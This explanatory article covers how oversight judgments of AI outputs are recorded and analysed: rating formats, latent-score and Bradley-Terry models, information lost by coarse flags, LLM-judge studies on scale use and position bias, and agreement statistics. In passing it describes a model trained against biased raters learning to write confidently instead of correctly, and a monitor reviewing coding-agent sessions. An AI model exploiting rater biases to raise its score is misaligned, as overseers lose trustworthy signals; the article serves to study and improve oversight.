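# Graded and Categorical Judgments as Oversight Signals for AI Behavior

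## The kinds of judgment an overseer can record

Developers cannot write a formula for most of what they want from an AI system, such as giving helpful answers and avoiding reckless ones. But people can judge the system's answers, and much of the work of steering and policing AI systems consists of collecting these judgments. A judge might record that an answer is acceptable, that it deserves four out of five, or that it is better than another answer. An oversight signal is a recorded judgment of an AI system's behavior that developers use to train, filter or monitor the system. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to rate or compare the outputs of AI systems.

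The rating form limits what a rater can record. Five formats cover most current practice, and one small example is enough to show how they differ.

### Four answers about a painkiller

Suppose a user asks an assistant how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) an adult can safely take in a day. The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams. The assistant produces four answers. The clear answer gives the right figure, explains how to space the doses and mentions that many cold remedies contain the same drug. The curt answer gives the same facts in one line. The incomplete answer is friendly and gives the right figure but doesn't mention cold remedies, so a reader with the flu could double the dose by accident. The dangerous answer is just as friendly but gives the limit as 12 grams.

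A binary flag is a yes/no judgment of one output, such as safe/unsafe or pass/fail. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply collect binary flags from ordinary users. A severity rating grades how bad an output or action is, on ordered levels or a numeric scale. A Likert rating grades one output on a short ordered scale, typically 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a simple version in which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means acceptable but nothing special, 2 means partially correct but confusing or incomplete, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful.

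The other two formats need a pair of answers. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better answer without saying by how much. In a graded comparison, the rater also records how strong the preference is, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Lambert describes a 5-point form with a tie in the middle and an 8-point form, from early work at the AI company Anthropic, which has no tie because the number of points is even. Practitioners often call these forms Likert scales too, because the rater again enters a single integer, although here it describes a pair of answers rather than one.

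| Format | What the rater records | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Binary flag | Clear and curt: safe. Dangerous: unsafe. Incomplete: depends on where the rules draw the line | How bad an unsafe answer is; any difference among safe ones |
| Severity rating | Clear and curt: none. Incomplete: minor. Dangerous: serious | Differences in quality among harmless answers |
| Likert rating (1–5) | Clear 5, curt 3, incomplete 2, dangerous 1 | Why an answer lost points; how large each step is |
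| Pairwise comparison | Clear beats curt; incomplete beats dangerous | The size of the gap; whether either answer is acceptable |
| Graded comparison | Clear slightly better than curt; incomplete significantly better than dangerous | Whether either answer is acceptable |

If the assistant had refused to answer, a rater using Lambert's scale, shown in the Likert row, would have to give it a 1 for being unhelpful. That is the same grade as the answer that could destroy someone's liver. A 1-to-5 scale of quality therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a 1-to-5 scale of harm.

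Comparisons also fail to record whether the preferred answer is correct. Lambert points out that it is often wrong, just better than the alternative. If one answer recommends 12 grams and another recommends 20, and both are wrong, a rater will prefer the 12, and the dataset will record this the same way as a preference for a clear answer over a curt one.

Developers can turn ratings into comparisons. UltraFeedback, which introduced a widely used dataset of AI-generated ratings, paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Turning comparisons into ratings takes extra information, because knowing which answer won does not establish whether either was acceptable. According to Lambert, developers who collect graded comparisons most commonly keep the direction of each preference and drop its strength before training. Anthropic did this with its 8-point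 scale.

### What the records are for

Developers use many of these judgments to train a reward model, which learns to give any output a numerical score. The standard setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgments of its answers and train the reward model on them, usually by showing it pairs of answers and adjusting it until the preferred answer gets the higher score. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No human needs to read these new answers, and any mistake the reward model learned from the raters affects the scoring of all of them.

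Reward models can also learn from binary flags. In Lambert's account, an outcome reward model trains on individual answers labeled correct or incorrect, rather than on pairs, and outputs the probability that an answer is correct.

Developers can also skip the reward model and use the judgment directly as the reward. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer and return 1 or 0. For tasks that are harder to check by a fixed rule, an LLM judge can grade each answer during training.

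A third use is training a safety classifier on labeled examples. The classifier is a separate model that predicts whether, or how badly, text breaks a policy. Developers run it alongside the assistant to block or filter outputs.

Judgments can also determine which cases a person reviews next. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. IT Brief UK reported that the system reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

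These uses require different things from the record. A review queue mostly needs the worst cases at the top. A classifier that blocks text needs a threshold, the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. Reinforcement learning has a much stricter requirement, because it needs numbers that it can sensibly average.

### A hidden score and its cut-points

One statistical model ties the five formats together. Assume that every answer has a position on a continuous scale of severity (or quality) that nobody can observe directly. This is its latent score. A rater perceives the score with some random error and reports whichever level the perception falls into. The borders between levels are the cut-points. If an answer has latent score $s$, the cut-points are $c_1 < c_2 < \dots$, and $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the rater's error, then

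$$P(\text{level } k) = F(c_k - s) - F(c_{k-1} - s),$$

with the outermost borders at minus and plus infinity.

Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial for psychologists, work through a simple case with cut-points at −1 and 1, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and a latent score of 0. The chance of the middle level is then 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. If the levels are "none", "minor" and "serious", and the incomplete painkiller answer has a score of 0, about 68% of raters will call the omission minor, 16% will see no problem, and 16% will call it serious. If the dangerous answer has a score of 2, 84% will call it serious, 16% will call it minor, and almost nobody will choose "none".

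A binary flag is the same model with a single cut-point, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes for the general two-level case. With the cut-point at 1, raters flag the incomplete answer 16% of the time and the dangerous one 84% of the time. If stricter rules move the cut-point to −1, they flag the incomplete answer 84% of the time and the dangerous one more than 99% of the time. The flags then separate the two answers much less well, even though the raters' perceptions haven't changed.

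A pairwise comparison records only the sign of the difference between two latent scores, as the rater perceives it. A graded comparison divides that difference into bands. Three strengths of preference in each direction and a band for "about equal" make seven levels, separated by six cut-points. Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the cut-points from the data, so developers don't have to decide in advance how much wider the "significantly better" band is than the "slightly better" band.

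The model makes the strong assumption that a single scale can capture everything the rater cares about. Curtness and danger do not obviously belong on the same scale, and Lambert concedes that modeling preferences at best compresses many dimensions into one number. The assumption persists because reinforcement learning requires a single number anyway, and because the mathematics is old and well understood.

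Psychologists and statisticians had developed most of the methods for recording and analyzing such judgments by 1952. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to place items such as handwriting specimens on a scale using only judgments of which was better. Rensis Likert introduced his rating scale in 1932 to measure attitudes. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste tests, where people judge more easily if they have few samples in front of them. The model gives each item a positive strength $\pi$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $\pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$, which depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and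 Firth, 2023) recounts that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found the model in the 1920s while rating chess players. In practice it gives nearly the same results as Thurstone's version, and most reward models are now based on it.

### What the numbers mean

Ordinal data give only the order of values, while cardinal data also give meaningful distances between them. Likert ratings look cardinal because they are numbers, but a rater's step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 2 to 3. Bürkner and Vuorre observe that "completely disagree" and "moderately disagree" may lie much closer together in a survey respondent's mind than "moderately disagree" and "moderately agree". Researchers tend to ignore this. Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke surveyed 68 psychology articles that analyzed ordinal data and found that all of them treated the data as cardinal, according to *Ordinal Models*,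 an online introduction to the subject.

The mistake can reverse a conclusion. Suppose one assistant gives two excellent answers about painkillers and one dangerous one, graded 5, 5 and 1, and another gives three curt answers, each graded 3. The first assistant has the higher average, 3.67 to 3. If the bottom grade is relabeled −10, which keeps the grades in the same order, the first assistant loses, 0 to 3. We can't tell from the ratings alone which labels are right. But someone has to choose the numbers for reinforcement learning, because it maximizes average reward and therefore treats them as cardinal.

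Comparisons don't avoid the problem, even though the Bradley-Terry model turns choices into distances. The model calculates those distances from how consistently people choose. If 99 raters in 100 prefer the clear answer to the curt one, it puts the two 4.6 units apart (the natural logarithm of 99). If 99 in 100 prefer the incomplete answer to the dangerous one, the gap is again 4.6 units. The distance measures how easily people can tell two answers apart, and they can all agree about a difference that matters little. Thurstone, who built his scale on the same principle, called it "at best an artificial construct".

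Raters also make two kinds of error. One is noise, random error that averages out. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 judgments cuts the noise to a tenth. Thurstone started from the observation that the same observer gives different answers when judging the same pair on different occasions. He also saw why a comparison might remove some of this noise. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, so the generosity cancels in the difference. He also named an opposite effect, in which one unusually fine specimen can make its neighbor look worse than it would alone.

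Bias is systematic error, so averaging more ratings doesn't remove it. If every rater slightly overrates confident prose, the average rating will be too high however many raters there are, and a model trained on those ratings can learn to write confidently instead of correctly. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in four open-weight LLM judges, since superseded. The researchers took pairs of answers on which a judge had already stated a preference, rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers, and in about 9% when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. Separate scoring may have been more stable partly because it produces many ties, which leave fewer verdicts to flip. On a second set of answers, which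 the researchers had matched for quality, the separate scores were identical 85% to 93% of the time.

Judges can disagree because their preferences differ, without either making an error. In an example from the 1952 paper that Bradley retells, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. One taster chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons and the other chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled totals for the three diets were 8, 12 and 10, which look like indifference even though the tasters had different preferences.

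How likely an output is to break a rule is different from how bad the breach would be, and this distinction causes trouble in safety work. Suppose reviewers are 90% sure the incomplete answer violates a policy on medical warnings, but the violation would do little harm, say 1 unit. Another answer recommends "a couple of tablets whenever it hurts", which perhaps one reader in five would take as permission for an overdose, with a harm of 50 units. The incomplete answer ranks first by likelihood (0.9 against 0.2) but second by likelihood times harm (0.9 against 10). A classifier's score of 0.9 usually expresses likelihood and a severity rating usually expresses harm, yet both often appear on a dashboard as "risk". The latent-score model makes them easy to confuse, because in that model worse answers also get flagged more often.

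Three questions therefore apply to each of the five formats. How much does one judgment reveal about the latent score, relative to the time the rater spends on it? Are the numbers calibrated, so that answers with a violation score of 0.7 break the rules about 70% of the time? When a model trains against the signal, does its score rise because its answers have improved, or because it has learned what the raters wrongly reward?

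## How much information one judgment carries

A judge who chooses among $K$ levels can record at most $\log_2 K$ bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A binary flag or a plain pairwise comparison carries at most 1 bit, a 1-to-5 rating 2.32 bits, an 8-point graded comparison 3 bits, and a score from 0 to 100, which has 101 levels, 6.66 bits.

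A format reaches this ceiling only if the judge uses all its levels equally often. If $p_k$ is the share of judgments at level $k$, the average information per judgment is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

and unequal shares make it smaller. Flags in safety work are often very unequal. If raters flag one output in 100, each flag or non-flag carries 0.08 bits on average, about a twelfth of the ceiling.

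Entropy also counts noise. A rater who flips a coin produces a full bit of entropy per judgment but no information about the answers. The useful part is the total entropy minus the entropy that remains when raters judge a single answer. In the painkiller example, raters flagged the dangerous answer 84% of the time and the incomplete one 16% of the time. If a batch contains equal numbers of each, half of all judgments are flags, so the entropy is 1 bit. Raters still split 84 to 16 over either answer alone, which accounts for 0.63 bits and leaves 0.37 bits that help tell the two kinds of answer apart. Under the stricter rules, where raters flagged the dangerous answer more than 99% of the time and the incomplete one 84% of the time, that falls to 0.08 bits.

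### What a flag loses

Bits are a natural measure of information when judgments sort outputs into a few kinds. When judgments are used to estimate a latent score on a continuous scale, statisticians use Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible judgments change as the score changes. If one judgment has Fisher information $I$, no unbiased estimate from $n$ independent judgments can have a variance below $1/(nI)$. A format with half the information per judgment therefore needs twice as many judgments for the same precision.

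In the latent-score model with normal error and a standard deviation of 1, a rater who could write down the exact perception would produce a record with a Fisher information of 1. With a threshold at $c$, the rater flags an answer of score $s$ with probability $p = \Phi(s - c)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As $s$ rises, $p$ rises at the rate $\varphi(s - c)$, the height of the normal curve at that point. A yes/no record has variance $p(1-p)$, and its information is the squared rate of change divided by that variance:

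$$I_{\text{flag}} = \frac{\varphi(s-c)^2}{\Phi(s-c)\,[1-\Phi(s-c)]}.$$

For an answer exactly at the threshold, $\varphi(0)^2 = 1/(2\pi) \approx 0.159$ and $\Phi(0) = 1/2$, so the information is 0.159/0.25, or $2/\pi \approx 0.64$. It falls to 0.242²/(0.841 × 0.159) ≈ 0.44 one standard deviation from the threshold and to 0.054²/(0.977 × 0.023) ≈ 0.13 at two standard deviations.

Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, obtain the same expression for sensors that can each send only one bit. About 157 flags carry as much information as 100 exact scores if the true value is at the threshold, and about 760 are needed if it is two standard deviations away. The 36% loss at the threshold is also familiar in health statistics. *Checking assumptions*, an article on how researchers record sex and gender, gives an example in which splitting a continuous variable at its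 median reduces statistical power as much as discarding 36% of the data.

The loss grows with distance because almost everyone gives the same verdict on an extreme case. Nearly all raters would flag both an answer that recommends 12 grams of acetaminophen and one that recommends 20, so the flags hardly distinguish the two answers.

Moving the threshold between measurements can preserve more information. Kipnis and Duchi prove that no scheme in which each sensor works independently can keep 64% of the information for every possible score, but that a single adjustment is enough to do so when there are many measurements. The first batch gives a rough estimate, and the second batch uses a threshold near it. This is hard to do with a content policy, which is supposed to apply the same threshold to every answer.

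A pairwise comparison comes closer because the other answer serves as the threshold. The same formula applies to the difference between the two scores. When raters split evenly over a pair, each choice carries 64% of the information in a full record of the difference the rater perceived. That falls to 7% when 99 in 100 raters prefer the clear answer to the curt one.

### What extra levels add

For any number of levels, Cabral Farias and Brossier (2013), in *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation*, give the general formula

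$$I = \sum_k \frac{(dP_k/ds)^2}{P_k},$$

where $P_k$ is the probability of level $k$. With normal error, $dP_k/ds = \varphi(c_{k-1}-s) - \varphi(c_k-s)$, the difference in the height of the curve at the level's two borders. Consider four levels with cut-points at −1, 0 and 1, and an answer at 0. Each outer level has a probability of 0.159 and a rate of change of 0.242 in size. Each inner level has a probability of 0.341 and a rate of 0.399 − 0.242 = 0.157. The total is 2 × (0.242²/0.159 + 0.157²/0.341), or about 0.88.

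| Distance from the threshold, or from the middle of the three cuts | Flag | Four levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 88% |
| 1 standard deviation | 44% | 78% |
| 2 standard deviations | 13% | 46% |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5% | 13% |

A four-level judgment carries as much information as about 1.4 flags in the middle of the scale and 3.5 flags two standard deviations from the middle. Most of its advantage comes from protecting against a misplaced flagging threshold.

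The position of the extra cut-points matters as much as their number. The earlier scale of "none", "minor" and "serious" had cut-points at −1 and 1. For the incomplete painkiller answer, at 0, that scale carries 74% of the full information, while a flag with its threshold at 1 carries 44%. For the dangerous answer, at 2, both carry 44%, because almost no rater hesitates between "none" and "minor" about a dose that would destroy the liver. A developer who wants to distinguish bad outputs from catastrophic ones needs another cut-point at the severe end.

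Cabral Farias and Brossier also show that adding a cut-point never reduces the information. When there are many levels, the loss shrinks with the square of their number, so doubling the levels cuts the loss to about a quarter. This holds only if the judge's error stays the same and the cut-points stay fixed. People may not be able to keep a hundred cut-points steady, and LLM judges don't use that many.

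### How many levels LLM judges use

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard ran the most direct test of this in *The Format is the Filter* (2026). They took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with 15,406 answers by various models, and had three LLM judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) score every answer in five formats. In three formats, the judge saw one answer at a time and either accepted or rejected it, rated it from 1 to 5, or scored it from 0 to 100. In the other two, the judge compared two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The anchored format compared each answer with one fixed answer to the same prompt, while the tournament compared every pair of answers to a prompt once. The judges gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers always took the most probable verdict.

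One way to count the levels a judge effectively uses is to divide 1 by the probability that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. If the judge uses $K$ levels equally often, this tie probability is $1/K$, so the effective number of levels is $K$. A judge who gives half of all answers a 4 and spreads the rest evenly over the other four grades has a tie probability of 0.25 + 4 × 0.0156 = 0.31, and so about 3.2 effective levels instead of 5.

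| Format | Effective levels | Prompts where answers tied for the top score | Top-scored answer was also GPT-4's top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept/reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| Rating, 1–5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| Score, 0–100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Anchored comparison | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 14–28 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

The ranges cover the three judges. The last column uses GPT-4's ratings from the original dataset as the reference, and picking an answer at random would succeed 36% of the time.

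The 0–100 scale has twenty times as many levels as the 1–5 scale, but the judges effectively used only two to three times as many. They used 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and between 75% and 99.6% of their judgments were multiples of five. DeepSeek gave 70% of all answers a score of 85, 75, 45 or 65. By a second measure, which is based on entropy and gives more weight to rarely used scores, the judges effectively used 9 to 12 levels of the 0–100 scale. That corresponds to 3.2 to 3.6 bits, about half the scale's maximum. The 1–5 ratings carried 1.9 to 2.2 bits, much closer to their maximum of 2.32.

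Changing the judge hardly affected how often ties occurred. Across the 15 combinations of judge and format, Gondara and colleagues attribute 97% of the variation in tie probability to the format and 0.4% to the judge. This is partly because a two-level format must produce ties at least half the time, but the judges were also similar in how much of each scale they used.

Ties are a problem when a developer must choose one answer. Suppose the developer wants the best of four answers as training data and the judge has accepted three. The accept/reject record doesn't distinguish among those three, so the pipeline picks one at random. With accept/reject verdicts, the pipeline had to pick at random in more than three quarters of the prompts.

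### A correlation that hides the ties

A developer who compares formats by a standard statistic may never notice the problem. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of items, adds 1 if both rankings order the pair the same way, subtracts 1 if they order it oppositely, and adds nothing if either has a tie. The version called tau-a divides the total by the number of pairs, $n_0$. The more common tau-b divides it by

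$$\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking.

Gondara and colleagues illustrate the difference with three answers. The correct order is *a*, *b*, *c*, and a binary judge accepts *a* and *b* and rejects *c*. This orders two pairs correctly (*a* over *c* and *b* over *c*) and leaves *a* and *b* tied. Tau-a is 2/3, or 0.67. Tau-b is 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82, because the tie makes the denominator smaller. Yet a developer who uses these verdicts to find the best answer will pick *a* only half the time.

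The real data showed the same pattern. With DeepSeek as the judge, accept/reject had the highest tau-b at 0.55, followed by the 1–5 rating at 0.53 and the 0–100 score at 0.52. The order was reversed for tau-a, with values of 0.22, 0.34 and 0.38 respectively. When the pipeline breaks ties at random, a tied pair is as likely to be ordered correctly as incorrectly, so its expected contribution is zero. Tau-a also counts ties as zero, so it is the better guide when judgments are used for selection.

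### Scores that reflect the order of the answers

The tournament shows that more effective levels don't always mean more useful information. It produced by far the most distinct scores, but its top-ranked answers matched GPT-4's less often than the 0–100 scale's did. One reason is slot bias, a tendency to choose whichever answer comes first, or second, in the prompt.

To measure slot bias, Gondara and colleagues had each judge repeat 500 anchored comparisons with the two answers swapped. They scored verdicts from +2 (first answer much better) to −2 (second much better). If $q$ is the judge's preference for the candidate and $b$ is its preference for the first slot, the verdict is $b + q$ when the candidate comes first and $b - q$ when it comes second. Half the sum of the two verdicts is $b$, the slot bias. It was −0.33 for both DeepSeek and Qwen, a mild preference for the second slot, and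 +0.89 for Nemotron, close to rating the first answer "slightly better" because of its position alone.

A cruder check supports the same conclusion. The design happened to include 4,000 comparisons of an answer with itself, where the only sensible verdict is a tie. Qwen called a tie in 99.6% of them and DeepSeek in 95.8%, but Nemotron in only 42.3%.

Position bias affected the tournament scores because the answer listed first always appeared first in its comparisons. For prompts with four answers, Nemotron's top choice was the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek's was the last-listed answer 44.6% of the time. Without position bias, both figures should have been 25%. Running every comparison in both orders would cancel this bias but double the number of comparisons, so the tournament's poor results are partly due to its schedule rather than to comparison itself. Running both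 orders doesn't cancel the judges' bias toward confident or wordy prose, which matters most once a model is trained against the judge.

### Does the extra detail make better models?

Gondara and colleagues used DeepSeek's scores to select training data. For each format, they kept the top-scored answer to every prompt, then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the best 10%, 25% or 50% of those answers. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with answers chosen at random and with the longest answers. They trained three models for each of the seven selection methods at each of the three sizes, 63 in total, and three more on all the answers. Four other LLM judges then compared the 66 models' responses to 300 new prompts against the highest-rated answers in the dataset.

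Using a judge to select training data improved the trained models. When half the prompts were kept, models trained on data selected by 1–5 ratings had win rates 5 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on randomly selected data, under all four evaluating judges. But no format beat another under more than one of the four. This is surprising because different formats led to very different selections. In the 10% training sets, any two formats had on average only 2% of their combined examples in common.

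One explanation is that the pool contained many good-enough answers, so any sensible filter found some. Another is that the experiment was too small. It could reliably detect differences of 3 to 5 percentage points, and the results don't rule out real differences of 6 to 11 points, depending on the evaluating judge. Accept/reject trailed the 1–5 rating in all 12 comparisons (four judges at three sizes) and the 0–100 score in 11 of 12, but these comparisons are not independent because the four judges graded the same trained models. The null result doesn't show that the formats are equivalent, and the consistent direction makes a small disadvantage for accept/reject more likely than not.

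The experiment was also limited to one pool of answers, one trained model and one judge's selections, and the slot bias affected the tournament's training data. It used GPT-4's ratings to choose the fixed answer in the anchored format and the answers that the trained models had to beat. GPT-4's ratings were also the reference throughout, so a format that agrees better with them isn't necessarily closer to people's judgments.

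### The 0–5 study

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with people in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (npj Artificial Intelligence). Twelve graduate students and six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twenty-five items came from each of six benchmarks, which covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and open-ended chat. Every person scored every item on all three scales, in random order.

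The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one judge ranks the items correctly but scores them all a point too high. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average LLM score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The average gap between the two scores was 11.1%, 11.5% and 12.2% of the scale's range, respectively.

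The study compared ranges of numbers, not numbers of levels, because raters could give fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5. The finding is therefore not a reason to use six levels. If coarseness were the cause, the 0–10 scale should have scored between the other two, but it scored lowest. The 0–5 scale also led 0–100 by only 0.013, and the best scale depended on the task. The 0–5 scale did best on four of the six benchmarks, while 0–100 did best on sentence similarity (0.928 against 0.905) and 0–10 on open-ended chat (0.570 against 0.517).

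Agreement varied far more between tasks than between scales. On the 0–5 scale, human-LLM agreement was at least 0.86 for similarity, toxicity and moral choices, and below 0.6 for summaries, truthfulness and chat. Individual LLMs were also inconsistent on the harder tasks. When Li and colleagues rescaled each LLM's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales, the LLMs' average agreement with themselves was 0.94 for sentence similarity but 0.74 for chat. A threshold tuned on the 0–5 scale therefore can't simply be multiplied by 20 and used on a 0–100 scale.

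### Getting a finer score out of a coarse format

Combining many coarse judgments can produce a finer one. If 84% of raters flag an answer, and their errors are independent and normal, the answer's latent score is estimated to be one standard deviation above the threshold, because $\Phi(1) = 0.84$. Kipnis and Duchi show that this estimate converges to the true score as the number of raters grows. With 100 raters, its standard error is about 0.13 for an answer at the threshold and 0.28 for an answer two standard deviations away.

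The method works only with noise. If every rater perceived the dangerous answer identically, all of them would flag it, and a thousand flags would carry no more information than one. Moschitta, Schoukens and Carbone (2018), in *Information and Statistical Efficiency When Quantizing Noisy DC Values*, work out how much noise is enough when an instrument rounds its readings to evenly spaced levels. If the noise has a standard deviation of about a third of the gap between levels, each reading keeps at least half of the information it had before rounding, wherever the true value lies. With much less noise, readings of a value between two rounding thresholds carry almost no information, however many one averages. With noise as large as the gap, rounding loses little information.

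An LLM judge that always returns its most probable grade is a noiseless instrument of this kind, since asking it again gives the same grade. If developers instead draw the grade at random according to the model's probabilities, repeated grades vary. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) collected ten such ratings per answer from each of 12 judges. A single rating matched the judge's most frequent rating for that answer 70% to 80% of the time for the steadiest judges and 40% to 50% for the least steady.

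With access to the model's probabilities, there is no need to collect the votes. Before it writes a grade, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "1", "2" and so on. The average of the grades, weighted by these probabilities, is

$$\hat{s} = \sum_k k \cdot P(\text{token } k),$$

which is the number that the average of many random votes would approach. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, give an example in which two stories both have 5 as their most probable grade, but the weighted averages are 3.84 and 3.31. The usual method calls a tie, and the weighted average picks a winner.

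Wang and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers with known human preferences, using four judge models that have since been superseded. The weighted average was more accurate than the most probable grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, accuracy on the RewardBench test rose from 84% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 79% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all of the gain came from pairs where the most probable grades tied. This happened in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o, and the weighted average chose the better answer in 72% of those. With a 99-level scale, the most probable grades still tied in 20% of pairs.

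The same method works on a yes/no question. Girrbach and colleagues asked four judges whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes", rather than the word itself, as the score. Across ten sets of paired answers, the judges chose the preferred answer 74% to 78% of the time, about the same as with ordinary 1–10 ratings. Weighted 1–10 ratings did better for three of the four judges, at 80% to 82%. For the fourth, Qwen3 14B, weighting cut accuracy from 74% to 64%, so the method needs testing on each judge.

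The probability of "yes" was a poorer measure of answer quality. It was mostly close to 0 or 1, and its correlation with graded ratings averaged about 0.5, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary 1–10 ratings. The judges were overconfident, which is again the problem of too little noise. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, where models graded political texts from 1 to 9. Weighting the grades by their probabilities improved most models' scores. But Llama-3.3-70B put so much probability on a single grade that its weighted scores for the negativity of campaign ads still clustered at about three values. These scores ranked the ads well but misrepresented the distances between them.

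Written reasoning makes judges more certain in the same way. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's grades had an average spread of 10% of the scale when it answered immediately and 4% when it first wrote an explanation. By the end of the explanation, the judge has usually committed to one grade. Across the four judges, leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of the weighted average by a mean of 6.5 points and that of the most probable grade by 1.4. That result comes from brief explanations by 2024 models and may not hold for judges trained to reason at length. For those judges, the obvious substitute is to average the grades from several separate chains of reasoning, since each chain can end in a different grade, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

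Limited access to token probabilities is also a practical obstacle. Companies that sell models through an online interface often return few or none. When Licht and colleagues used GPT-4o, the interface listed only the 20 most probable tokens, and for more than 90% of the texts at least one of the nine grades was missing from the list. Missing grades have low probabilities, so they barely change the average. If the interface returns no probabilities at all, the developer can recover the spread only by sampling repeatedly and paying for each sample.

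## How reliably people rate and compare

The formulas so far assumed that the rater's error was known, but developers have to measure it. They rarely have an answer key for quality or harm, so they usually measure how often raters agree. Different agreement statistics can give very different figures for the same judgments.

### One set of grades, five statistics

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, grade the harm in ten outputs as 0 (none), 1 (minor), 2 (serious) or 3 (severe).

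| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

They give six outputs the same grade, so their raw agreement is 60%. Some of that could be luck, since both of them use 0 a lot. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned the same mix of grades at random. For Ana and Ben, $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.27. Kappa is therefore 0.33/0.73, or 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

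Plain kappa counts a disagreement between "none" and "minor" as heavily as one between "none" and "severe". Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. The usual quadratic version is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared gap expected by chance. Ana and Ben are never more than one level apart, so their average squared gap is 0.4, compared with 2.46 expected by chance, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.84.

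Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if each rater grades only some of the outputs. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average distance between grades of the same output and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two grades in the pool. With the nominal distance, which is 0 for equal grades and 1 for unequal ones, Ana and Ben's alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.753 = 0.47. The ordinal distance between grades $c$ and $k$ depends on how many grades lie between them:

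$$\delta(c,k) = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of times the raters used grade $g$. Ana and Ben together used 0 eight times, 1 five times, 2 four times and 3 three times. The distance between 0 and 1 is (13 − 6.5)² = 42.25, and the distance between 0 and 3 is (20 − 5.5)² = 210.25. Averaging gives $D_o$ = 11.7 and $D_e$ = 63.8, so alpha is 0.82. Quadratic weighted kappa treats the grades as cardinal, because it squares differences between the grade numbers. Ordinal alpha needs only their order and how often raters used them.

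Now collapse the four levels into a flag.

| Statistic | Four levels | Flag for serious or severe | Flag for severe only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, nominal | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

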